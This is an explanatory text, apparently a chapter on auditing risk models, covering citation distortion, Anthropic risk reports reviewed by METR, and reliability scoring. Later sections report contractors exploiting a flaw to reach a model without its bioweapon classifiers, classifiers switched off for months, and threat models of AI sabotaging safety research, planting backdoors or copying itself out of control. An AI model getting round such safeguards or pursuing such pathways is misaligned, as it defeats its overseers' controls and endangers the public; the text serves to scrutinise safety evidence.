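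J. Graham Cogley, a researcher at Trent University in Ontario, traced the sentence about area to a different source, a 1996 UNESCO report by V. M. Kotlyakov. Kotlyakov had made a rough estimate for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and he gave the year as 2350. Cogley thought 2035 was probably a typing error. The Himalayan glaciers cover about 33,000 square kilometres, a fifteenth of the starting area the IPCC gave for them.

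| Document | Disappearance of Himalayan glaciers | Shrinkage from 500,000 to 100,000 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlyakov, 1996 | – | The world's glaciers outside the polar regions, by 2350 |
| Hasnain's unpublished report, 1999 | No date | – |
| *Down to Earth* (Indian magazine), April 1999 | By 2035, likelihood "very high" | By 2035, credited to Kotlyakov |
| *New Scientist*, June 1999 | Central and eastern Himalayas only, "could disappear" by 2035 | – |
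| WWF, 2005 | By 2035, likelihood "very high" | – |
| IPCC, 2007 | By 2035 "and perhaps sooner", likelihood "very high" | Himalayan glaciers, by 2035 |

*Down to Earth* had printed close versions of both sentences, one after the other and with the wrong year, eight years before the IPCC did. An auditor who stopped at the WWF report would have graded the first sentence as fully supported, while one who went on to Hasnain's report would have graded its support as "none". An auditor could have caught the error in the second sentence by comparing its date and the glaciers it covers with Kotlyakov's, or by looking up the size of the Himalayan glaciers.

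In January 2010, after the claim had caused a controversy in India, the IPCC (2010) acknowledged that the estimates were "poorly substantiated". Its procedures allowed authors to use material that had not been peer reviewed if they examined "the quality and validity of each source", but the authors did not do this. The IPCC stood by the conclusion of its overall synthesis, which predicted faster glacier loss during the century and did not mention 2035. However, part of the faulty paragraph had reached the technical summary.

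Cogley called the paragraph a bad error in a report that was for the most part highly accurate. Critics found the error by disputing a startling claim, so we can't use it to judge the accuracy of the rest of the 938-page report. Estimating the fault rate would require checking a random sample of paragraphs.

### How citation chains distort claims

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped this kind of distortion across the medical literature on one belief. The belief was that the muscles of people with the disease inclusion body myositis produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages them. Greenberg collected 242 papers with statements about this belief and the 675 citations that connected them. A second investigator checked the data extracted from 17 per cent of the papers, including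 all those with original data.

Four papers from a single laboratory reported data in favour of the belief, and six papers contained data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, researchers had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to original data. Nobody had refuted the other six, but later authors did not cite them. Greenberg calls this pattern citation bias. An auditor who checks citations one at a time will miss it, because every cited paper supports the claim. Finding it takes a separate search for evidence the modellers left out.

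Greenberg describes another distortion, amplification, in which authors cite reviews and other papers that contain no data on a claim, so readers see the claim repeated without new evidence for it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636. Supportive citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to the next, grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Of all the paths in the network, 95 per cent ran through four reviews by one research group.

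Some authors changed the meaning of what they cited. One paper reported none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation of the belief, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths. In other papers, citation alone turned a hypothesis about the order in which the damage occurs into a stated fact. Nine of the 37 citations for that point led to papers that contained no statement about it. In the terms above, the auditor would grade these nine "none", a hypothesis cited as fact "partial" at best, and the paper cited as confirmation closer to "contrary".

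To test how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every author who made a supportive statement also acknowledged the comparable critical papers available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities, by a measure similar to those search engines use to rank web pages. Greenberg did not test whether the belief is true. The study covers only one belief, but others have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same habits among surgeons who remove secondary tumours from the lung, where an article questioning the operation's value was cited only twice in a network of 72 studies. In research on the chemical bisphenol A, papers that concluded it was harmful were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not, according to *Selective citation in scientific literature*.

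A citation chain may also lead to no primary source. Researchers who traced a claim about how often physicians die by suicide could not find one. According to a reviewer's summary in *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"*, every chain ended in a claim without a citation, a document with no apparent claim, or a document the researchers could not access. In such cases, an auditor grades the support "none" and records where each chain stopped, so that nobody has to repeat the search.

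Claims about AI and biological weapons once rested on similar chains. In 2023 a blogger who writes as 1a3orn followed the citations in a policy paper by Seger and colleagues, who had argued that the most capable AI models may be too dangerous to release openly. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn concluded that none of the citations on biological weapons gave good evidence for the danger. Some led to statements by Anthropic about data it had not published. The rest led back to one classroom exercise, in which students without scientific training had an hour to question chatbots about causing a pandemic. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show what the chatbots had added.

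Researchers have since compared people using language models with people using only the internet. In a 2024 RAND study, teams with models planned attacks no better than teams without them. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Active Site published a trial in 2026 in which 153 novices did laboratory work. About 5 per cent of those with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The evidence that models help people plan is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help with laboratory work, and models have improved since all three studies. Even if 1a3orn was right about the 2023 citations, that would not show that the danger was small.

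### A survey of sixteen people

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated research and development. The worry is that AI systems could take over most research and speed up progress so much that they upset the balance of power or escape human control. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low", because its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to fully automating research in key fields.

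Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had the abilities of an entry-level researcher. On one internal set of research tasks, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had chosen for ruling this out. In the model's system card, Anthropic explained that its judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and conceded that the case was more tenuous than for any previous model. Anthropic had asked the staff whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. In the risk report, Anthropic summarised the result by writing that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

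The system card contains the first answers. Eleven people thought replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of the last five gave other answers that seemed to conflict with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The risk report doesn't mention that five of the 16 had first answered otherwise.

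METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the section in March and April 2026 under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the report had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer.

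The answer scale is a bigger problem than the miscount. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would have obtained the same result whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 40 per cent or at one in a thousand, so the survey is weak support for a risk rating of "very low".

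The survey also falls short on the other points of comparison. The questionnaire asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but Anthropic left that word out of its report, which made the result sound slightly stronger. Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and had all said no, about 17 per cent of staff could still hold the opposite view, by the formula above. Some of their experience was with versions of the model before the final one.

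METR thought Anthropic's survey method might also have pushed answers towards low risk. Anthropic told staff at the start of the questionnaire that it was a main input to the decision on whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but the follow-ups could only reduce the number of higher-risk answers. They would not have revealed whether any of the other 11 people had also misread the question.

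METR rated the report's main claims on three dimensions. The first, adequacy of information, is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, without ambiguities it could easily have removed. The second, analytical rigor, is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic was candid about the strength of its evidence. METR could rate both as "sufficient", "significant issues" or "critical issues", and it reserved "critical issues" for faults that would make it significantly disagree with a key conclusion. The third is METR's own agreement with the claim, which it could base on evidence from any source.

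| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
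| The same would hold if all AI developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about this, it must write fuller reports | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

These ratings come from a second version of the review, in which METR allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the first version, METR rated the miscounted answer a significant issue under adequacy of information.

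METR was uncertain about the second claim partly because the danger may not require full automation. If AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments, while people chose only the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an "early proxy" for research in other fields.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, along with months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. A register should therefore list Anthropic's survey as partial support for "the risk is very low" and METR's tests as a separate source of further support. METR recommended that future surveys use a larger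 sample and neutral wording, and either include an option such as "below 1 per cent" or let respondents give any percentage.

A document can be easy to audit and still have weak evidence. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) called an updated version of the same Anthropic report "highly audit-ready" because it sets out the threat, safeguards and remaining risk for each danger. Samadi scores documents from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories and separately labels confidence in the evidence. OpenAI's promise to publish safety test results, for example, scored 61 out of 100 with medium confidence. The separate label is useful because good organisation would offset weak evidence in a single combined score.

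### Checking citations automatically

Reading 300 sources takes weeks, so auditors have good reason to use language models. Wu and colleagues tested this approach in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). Their program, SourceCheckup, uses a language model to judge whether a web page supports a medical statement, and it agreed with doctors in about 88 per cent of cases. They also found that about 30 per cent of the statements made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with access to web search, had no support in the pages it cited.

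An accuracy of 88 per cent is enough to sort claims but not to give them final grades. If 21 of 300 claims are faulty, close to the 7.2 per cent in ecology, and the program judges 88 per cent of both faulty and sound claims correctly, it would flag about 52 claims. Of those, 18 or 19 would be faulty, and the program would miss two or three other faulty claims. A person could read the sources for the flagged claims and for any others that strongly affect the result, instead of the sources for all 300. Wu and colleagues used models well behind today's best, so a current program may do better, but an auditor should measure its accuracy on a sample of the register before relying on it.

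AI research tools can also get versions and dates wrong. Samadi began with a "Deep Research" dossier, the usual name for a report compiled by such a tool, and checked it against the original documents. The dossier dated an OpenAI policy to September 2025, but the date on its cover is April 2025. The dossier also relied on version 2.0 of a Google DeepMind policy when version 3.1 was current.

Software can do some parts of an audit without understanding the text. Once Greenberg had built the citation network, algorithms alone could find the most authoritative papers and detect amplification. Identifying which papers contained relevant data, and where a hypothesis had come to be presented as fact, required careful reading. Current language models can also do much of that reading when the task is to compare a sentence with a passage.

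Judging the quality of research is a different task from checking that a source supports a claim. If an auditor had asked a program to compare Anthropic's risk report with the system card, it would have found "none of the participants" in one and "0 of 16" in the other, and passed the claim. METR's main objections were to faults in the survey itself: the answer scale, the framing and the one-sided follow-up. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether language models can judge research by asking them to choose between the proposals in 92 pairs of AI safety research plans. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. With 92 pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Choosing between proposals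 is not quite the same as finding flaws in a finished survey, but these results are a good reason to leave the grading of important evidence to people who know the field.

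## Finding unsupported assumptions

An auditor can't check a claim against its source if it has none. In the register of the invented cyberattack model, entry C-12 (damage per success stays at $40 million with AI) never had a source. Entry C-04 (8 attempts a year with AI) became unsupported when the auditor found that the survey cited for it had counted managers' opinions. A search for entries labelled "bare assumption" finds both in seconds, and following their links forward shows that the $960 million of expected damage with AI depends on both.

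Other assumptions are harder to find. Some sit behind a source that doesn't justify them, and some were never written down.

### Sources without a warrant

Auditors should search separately for entries that have a source but no warrant, because these look nearly complete. They can then try to write the missing warrant themselves. If the only one they can think of is doubtful, they have found an unsupported assumption.

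Numbers borrowed from safety rules often have a source that doesn't support the way a risk model uses them. Rasmussen's team was supposed to estimate reactor risk realistically, but Lewis and colleagues found that regulatory caution had influenced its choice of uncertain parameters throughout the study. A rule can show that a cautious value is safe to use when licensing a reactor, but a reader who takes that value for the most likely one will overestimate the risk.

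The claim about automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered every key field, but much of the evidence, including the staff survey, concerned only AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for the other fields, and METR wanted an explicit argument for that step.

The proxy works if AI automates AI research before it automates any other field. This is plausible because AI research happens mostly on computers and AI developers work hard to make their models good at programming. But AI could also advance faster in a field where a computer can easily check the answers, since a model can practise there without waiting for slow and expensive experiments. If another field is automated before AI research, the proxy gives no warning about that field. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) expects other fields to lag behind AI research,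 with the possible exception of narrow ones such as mathematics.

By August, Anthropic had started to collect evidence about the other fields directly. According to thezvi, one person it interviewed estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by about 10 per cent. Estimates for biotechnology were that physical bottlenecks still prevented AI from shortening development much. Anthropic also looked at energy, semiconductors, weapons and several other technologies. One interview about robotics is thin evidence, but readers can judge it, as they could not with an unexplained proxy. In a register, the February claim would need two entries, one for "AI research is not close to automation", which is the only part the survey supports, and one for "no other key field will be automated sooner".

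### Asking what would make a step fail

A register contains only the assumptions the modellers thought of. To find the ones they left out, an auditor can write down the opposite of each step in the model and list the ways that opposite could come true.

The opposite of step 1 in the cyberattack model is "AI does not help criminals enter more networks". That could happen if criminals cannot obtain a capable AI system, which the warrant for C-06 already mentions, or if companies use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, which no entry mentions. The modellers have therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that companies' defences stay the same. If better defences cancelled the attackers' gain, the chance of step 1 would stay at 0.4 and expected damage with AI would be $640 million. The auditor gives the assumption its own entry so somebody has to find evidence for it or admit there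 is none.

An attempt fails at step 3 when criminals take over a company's key systems but don't halt its work. In the model, this happens 24 times a year with AI, since 48 attempts get past step 2 and half of those fail at step 3. The modellers count all 24 as harmless, but criminals who control a company's systems can copy its customer data and demand money to keep it private. If each of the 24 attempts did $10 million of damage, the total would rise from $960 million to $1.2 billion.

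Intelligence analysts have a similar exercise called the key assumptions check. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a US government handbook, describes it in four steps. Analysts write down their current conclusion, then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Finally, they keep only the premises the conclusion depends on and note what information would undermine each one.

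The primer's example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington-area snipers. Police and the public looked for a white van, but the two killers were driving a blue car. Investigators could have found that the assumption was unsupported by writing "the sniper drives a white van" on a list and asking how anyone knew, without having to prove that there was no van.

Analysts also ask whether a premise that was true in the past may no longer be, which is particularly useful with AI. For example, the $40 million in C-12 comes from the model's baseline, in which criminals have little or no AI.

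An outsider should take part in the check. Modellers who have worked together for months tend to share unstated premises, and a newcomer has to ask about them to follow the model.

### The relief valves at Browns Ferry

A formula can also contain an unstated assumption. In March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables that controlled much of its safety equipment. To keep the reactor cool, operators relied partly on four relief valves, which let out steam and lowered the pressure enough for the remaining pumps to force water in. The valves failed after 5.5 hours.

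Rasmussen's team estimated how likely it was that the valves would have failed even earlier, and arrived at 63 per cent. Lewis and colleagues examined the calculation in their review. The team had assumed that the time to failure follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of failing before time *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the average time to failure. The team had only one observation, so both *t* and *T* were 5.5 hours. The chance is then 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

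This result provides no information about the valves. The method would have given 63 per cent whether they failed after ten minutes or ten days, because *t*/*T* equals 1 whenever the average comes from the single time under study. One observation is also too little to estimate the average precisely. If failure times were exponentially distributed, a single failure at 5.5 hours would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any average between about 1.5 and 217 hours.

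The choice of distribution was a worse fault. An exponential distribution suits parts that break at random, with the same chance of failing in the next hour however long they have already worked. With an average time to failure of 5.5 hours, it implies a 17 per cent chance of failure in the first hour. But the four valves failed together because the shared supply of compressed air that operated them had run out. A supply big enough for 5.5 hours is very unlikely to run out in the first hour unless it leaks or starts partly empty.

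Asking what made the valves fail would have replaced the formula with questions that plant staff could answer, such as how much air the supply held and how quickly the valves used it. The answers would also have suggested a remedy, because operators can restore the valves by restoring the air, but can do nothing comparable about a part that fails at random.

In a register, the 63 per cent would have appeared as a derivation from a real observation, with correct arithmetic. An auditor could have found the fault only in the warrant, by trying to complete the sentence "failure times are exponential because ...".

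In the invented laboratory test, where volunteers with AI entered 6 of 10 practice networks, the auditor should also ask what stopped them in the other four. If the volunteers ran out of time, criminals with months to spare would probably get into some of those networks too, which would make 0.6 too low. If the four networks had a defence that the AI system could not overcome, criminals would also fail against companies with the same defence, however many times they tried.

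### Defeaters

Safety engineers call a reason for doubting an argument a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to treat defeaters in their own arguments the way they already treat hazards, by searching for them systematically and logging each one and what was done about it. They hope this will counter confirmation bias, since people who write a safety case are trying to show that their system is safe. Outside reviewers also help, but they usually see the case only occasionally and late in its development.

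An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not justify the claim. For C-06, an example would be a finding that the volunteers started the test with a working password. The 0.6 would then have no support, but it could still be right. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as police records in which groups with AI entered only 3 companies in 10. Whoever maintains the register needs to find new support for an undercut entry, but probably needs to change the value of a rebutted one.

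Once engineers have found a potential defeater, they have to defeat it, either by showing through closer analysis that the doubt is unfounded or by changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. In the password example, the modellers might find in the test report that the volunteers had to steal the password first. The register should record both the doubt and the answer so that the next auditor doesn't have to raise it again.

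Bloomfield and Rushby also look for defeaters by asking whether the smaller claims in an argument guarantee the larger one. In their example, an engineer argues that a testing process is sound because the method of judging results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the tested software is the actual software. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could spoil the tests, so the engineer has to add that as a side claim and support it with evidence. The invented model needs a similar side claim, that criminals do no damage unless they complete all three steps. Stating this claim makes the problem of stolen data much easier to see.

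For a whole argument, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a "countercase", which argues for the opposite of the main claim. A modelling team could ask one member to argue that expected damage with AI is below $500 million a year. That person would have strong reason to attack C-04 and C-12, which colleagues who want to publish the model may prefer not to question.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as engineers eliminate reasons for doubting it. If someone claims that a lamp will light when they press the switch, the doubts are that the bulb is faulty, that there is no power, or that the switch is not connected. Checking that the bulb works eliminates the first doubt. The method also includes undermining defeaters, which are doubts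 about the evidence itself, such as the possibility that a laboratory recorded its results wrongly.

Engineers can summarize the state of the argument as a count of eliminated doubts, such as "1 of 3 eliminated". This shows progress but is a poor measure of confidence. A team that thinks of only one doubt and eliminates it scores 1 of 1, while a team that works harder, thinks of ten and eliminates eight may appear less certain. An auditor learns more from the list of remaining doubts than from the score.

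### Contractor traffic without filters

Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check conversations with its models and block those that might help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can support a claim that such misuse is unlikely by testing how often its classifiers catch harmful requests. The results apply only to conversations that the classifiers check, so the argument also assumes that they check every conversation. This assumption is easy to leave out because it seems obvious.

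Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on some of its traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. It affected all traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker.

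The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging, so an auditor who searched the logs for unblocked conversations would have found nothing wrong. Comparing counts from two different systems, such as the exchanges Anthropic paid its vendors for and the exchanges the classifiers checked, would have been better because a difference of 133 million would have been hard to overlook.

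High average coverage would not have been very reassuring either. Suppose classifiers check 99 per cent of all traffic and block 95 per cent of the harmful requests they check. If harmful requests were spread evenly, the classifiers would block about 94 per cent of them. But an attacker who gets a job with a vendor sends every request through the unchecked 1 per cent, and the classifiers block none of them.

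After finding the gap, Anthropic used a Claude model to search everything people had written on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

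The sample of 30 is the weakest part of this review. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that a vendor could probably have hired an attacker before April 2026, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Harmful requests would have looked normal in that job. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Even if all 30 were harmless, as many as about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95 per cent confidence. Reading the other 348 would have shown how many of the flagged transcripts were concerning, and would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

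Anthropic's February report did not treat the human feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. In August, the company raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues" that it does not know about. When one assumption of the form "this safeguard is running" turns out to be false, similar assumptions deserve less trust, because the same people probably checked them in the same way.

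The August report contains more evidence for this. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, which ran without the blocking classifiers for about two weeks of the time they had access. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic also reports that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had not worked for several generations of models, "without anyone noticing".

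A reviewer who reads only the finished document can challenge its arguments but is unlikely to discover such things. Learning whether a safeguard is on, for example, requires looking at the running system. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe the assessment as relatively lightweight.

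### Ranking the assumptions

These methods can uncover dozens of assumptions, and a small team cannot investigate them all. The team should start with those that have weak support and a large effect on the result.

In 1990, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published a notation that records both, called NUSAP after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For C-06, the numeral is 0.6, the unit is successful entries per attempt, and the spread is the interval of 0.26 to 0.88 from ten attempts. The assessment is an overall judgment of how reliable the number is. The pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced the number, whereas NASA uses the word "pedigree" for the history of a piece of data.

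Assessors usually give each score on a scale from 0 to 4. The criteria vary between fields, but four are common:

- **Proxy:** how closely the thing measured matches the thing the model needs.
- **Empirical basis:** how much data there is, from speculation (0) to a large set of direct measurements (4).
- **Method:** how well established the procedure is.
- **Validation:** whether anyone has compared the number with independent measurements.

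The table applies these criteria to four entries of the invented model. The last two columns show a range for each parameter and how expected damage with AI changes when only that parameter varies across its range.

| Entry | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Total out of 16 | Range | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-12, damage per success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $10 million to $160 million | $240 million to $3.84 billion |
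| C-04, attempts per group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 to 12 | $600 million to $1.44 billion |
| C-08, step 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0.10 to 0.50 | $240 million to $1.2 billion |
| C-06, step 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 to 0.7 | $800 million to $1.12 billion |

By this table, C-12 is the first priority because it has almost no support and the highest result in its range is 16 times the lowest. A team should therefore find out what successful attacks cost before it repeats the laboratory test behind C-06 with more networks. That test is the sort of evidence that attracts attention, and repeating it could easily use up the team's budget.

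C-08 should come second if the model's purpose is to inform the regulator's decision, because changing its value within its range can take expected damage below the regulator's limit of $500 million. C-04 has weaker support than C-08, but expected damage stays above the limit across C-04's whole range. C-04 still matters in combination. If groups make 5 attempts each and the chance of step 1 is 0.5, expected damage is exactly $500 million.

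C-06 and C-08 have the same total for different reasons. C-06 relies on test data about a substitute for the quantity used in the model, while C-08 relies on experts who estimated the right quantity but had little data. A better test could improve C-06 and would do less for C-08. The register should therefore keep the separate scores, because the total doesn't show where each entry is weak. The totals are also only a rough guide, because the criteria may not be equally important and a score of 8 does not mean twice as much support as a score of 4. Two people should score the entries separately and discuss any differences.

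### How the ranges affect the ranking

The invented model multiplies its four parameters, so a 10 per cent change in any of them changes expected damage by 10 per cent. C-12 ranks first only because its range is wide. The ranking therefore depends on how the modellers chose the ranges.

The result is a product of the parameters, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If the parameters vary independently and each is spread evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale, each parameter's share of the variance in the logarithm of the result is proportional to the square of ln(highest/lowest). For the four entries in the table, C-12 accounts for 69 per cent of this variance, C-08 for 23 per cent, C-04 for 7 per cent and C-06 for 1 per cent.

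The 1 per cent is misleading because nothing in the laboratory test justifies a range as narrow as 0.5 to 0.7. With the full interval of 0.26 to 0.88, C-06 accounts for 12 per cent. C-12 still ranks first, but C-06 moves ahead of C-04 and can reverse the regulator's decision.

Sensitivity tests tend to miss the worst assumptions when ranges are chosen carelessly, because modellers often leave a number they haven't examined as a single value. If they had left C-12 at $40 million, the test would have shown that it had no effect. To avoid this, the modellers can ask for the lowest and highest plausible values of every parameter before they ask for a best guess, as the IDEA protocol does, and treat a missing range as a fault in the register. For a bare assumption, the range is also a guess. The $10 million and $160 million are a quarter of the original figure and four times that figure, and the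 entry should record this.

In a 2005 study of an energy model, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues plotted each parameter's pedigree, a rating of how well it is supported, against its influence on the result. Parameters that are both influential and weakly supported fall in one corner of such a plot, so a reader can see whether the model's main conclusion depends on them.

### Missing pathways

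A sensitivity test varies the numbers in a model, so it cannot reveal a pathway for which the model has no numbers. The invented model leaves out the cost of data thefts that don't halt the victim's work. Changing the chance of step 3 or the damage per success does not add that cost, so even a very wide range of results can exclude the true value.

The *Reactor Safety Study* concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the risk. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced, and the fire at Browns Ferry had already shown how much equipment a single fire could disable. They also pointed out that event trees and fault trees can never be mathematically complete. They thought modellers should work towards completeness and be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that what they left out is small.

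Anthropic's August report at least states the assumption openly. One of the main claims in its misalignment section is "Threat modeling is sufficient", so Anthropic has to give reasons, which readers can dispute. The section covers eight pathways, including AI systems undermining safety research, planting backdoors in code and copying themselves out of the company's control. thezvi considers the list useful but rejects the claim, because Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then explained how it had dealt with each. Its success with them is therefore weak evidence about dangers it did not think of. A "held out test set", meaning cases that nobody had prepared for, would be better evidence. thezvi also objects that the section concentrates on AI systems that intend harm and pays too little attention to those that cause it while pursuing something else.

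Modellers of cyberattacks could run such a test by fixing their list of pathways, asking someone else to collect reports of attacks they had not seen, and counting how many of those attacks fit the list. If all of 20 randomly chosen attacks fit, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the list covers at least 86 per cent of reported attacks. If an attack did not fit, such as a data theft that never halted the victim's work, they would know which pathway to add. Modellers of disasters that have never happened have no such reports, so they can only use near misses, accidents in related fields and the imagination of people who did not build the model.

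### Assumptions that have to stay

Some assumptions remain no matter how long the team works. Every warrant depends on further claims, and an auditor can always ask for the evidence behind those too. Other assumptions concern things nobody can know yet, such as how criminals will use an unreleased AI system.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule for when to stop investigating. They argue that a belief is justified when people have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Minor doubts can stay if someone has examined and deliberately accepted them. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against collecting evidence "just in case", which makes a safety case long and can lead people to reject a good system. By this rule, the modellers could accept an untested assumption about the length of a working day in the victim's company if no plausible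 value would move expected damage across the limit. They could not accept C-12, because its plausible values put expected damage on both sides of the limit.

If the modellers cannot find better evidence about C-12, they can report a threshold instead of a single estimate. Lewis and colleagues recommended that where data are inadequate, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond an upper or lower bound. With 24 successful attacks a year, expected damage reaches the $500 million limit when each success costs about $21 million. The modellers can therefore report that AI pushes expected damage over the limit if a successful attack costs more than that, and that they do not know whether it does. An insurer or a police force with records of past ransoms may be able to tell the regulator which side of $21 million is more likely, even if it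 cannot give an exact figure.

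## Finding evidence that has been counted twice

Auditors have to compare entries with one another to find evidence that the modellers have counted twice, because each entry can have a sound source and a clear warrant when checked alone.

### A formal definition

Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, define double counting precisely. They study reputation systems, which websites use to combine many people's ratings of a seller. Their method, evidence-based subjective logic, tracks how much evidence is behind each opinion.

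An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If *p* observations support the claim and *n* count against it, the standard version of the logic sets

belief = *p*/(*p* + *n* + 2), disbelief = *n*/(*p* + *n* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*p* + *n* + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. To combine two opinions, an analyst adds up the observations behind them.

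In the invented laboratory test, volunteers with AI entered 6 of 10 practice networks, which gives a belief of 0.50, a disbelief of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Suppose the laboratory also presented the test at a conference, and a modeller lists the report and the conference paper as two sources. The modeller then counts 12 successes and 8 failures instead of 6 and 4, and uncertainty falls to 0.09, although nobody has tested another network.

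Pieces of evidence can be validly added together only if they are independent. Škorić and colleagues call two observations independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other, and two pieces of evidence independent if they come from independent observations. Double counting means combining opinions when the evidence behind one depends on the evidence behind the other.

This condition is too strict for testing a claim if we read it literally. If volunteers enter most of the networks in one test, a second laboratory will probably see something similar because both are measuring the same thing. For a risk model, it is more useful to ask whether the observations would still be related if we already knew whether the claim was true. Two accounts of the same test would still be related, unlike the results of two separate tests.

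The definition depends on observations rather than on who reports them. Škorić and colleagues point out that a single sensor can supply independent evidence at different times. Two otherwise unconnected organisations can also publish the same observation, so counting the names in a register's source column is a poor way to measure how much evidence there is.

### How much difference it makes

Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that criminals are using an AI system. A security company then reports that they are. The modeller judges that such a report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, so the probability is now 31 per cent.

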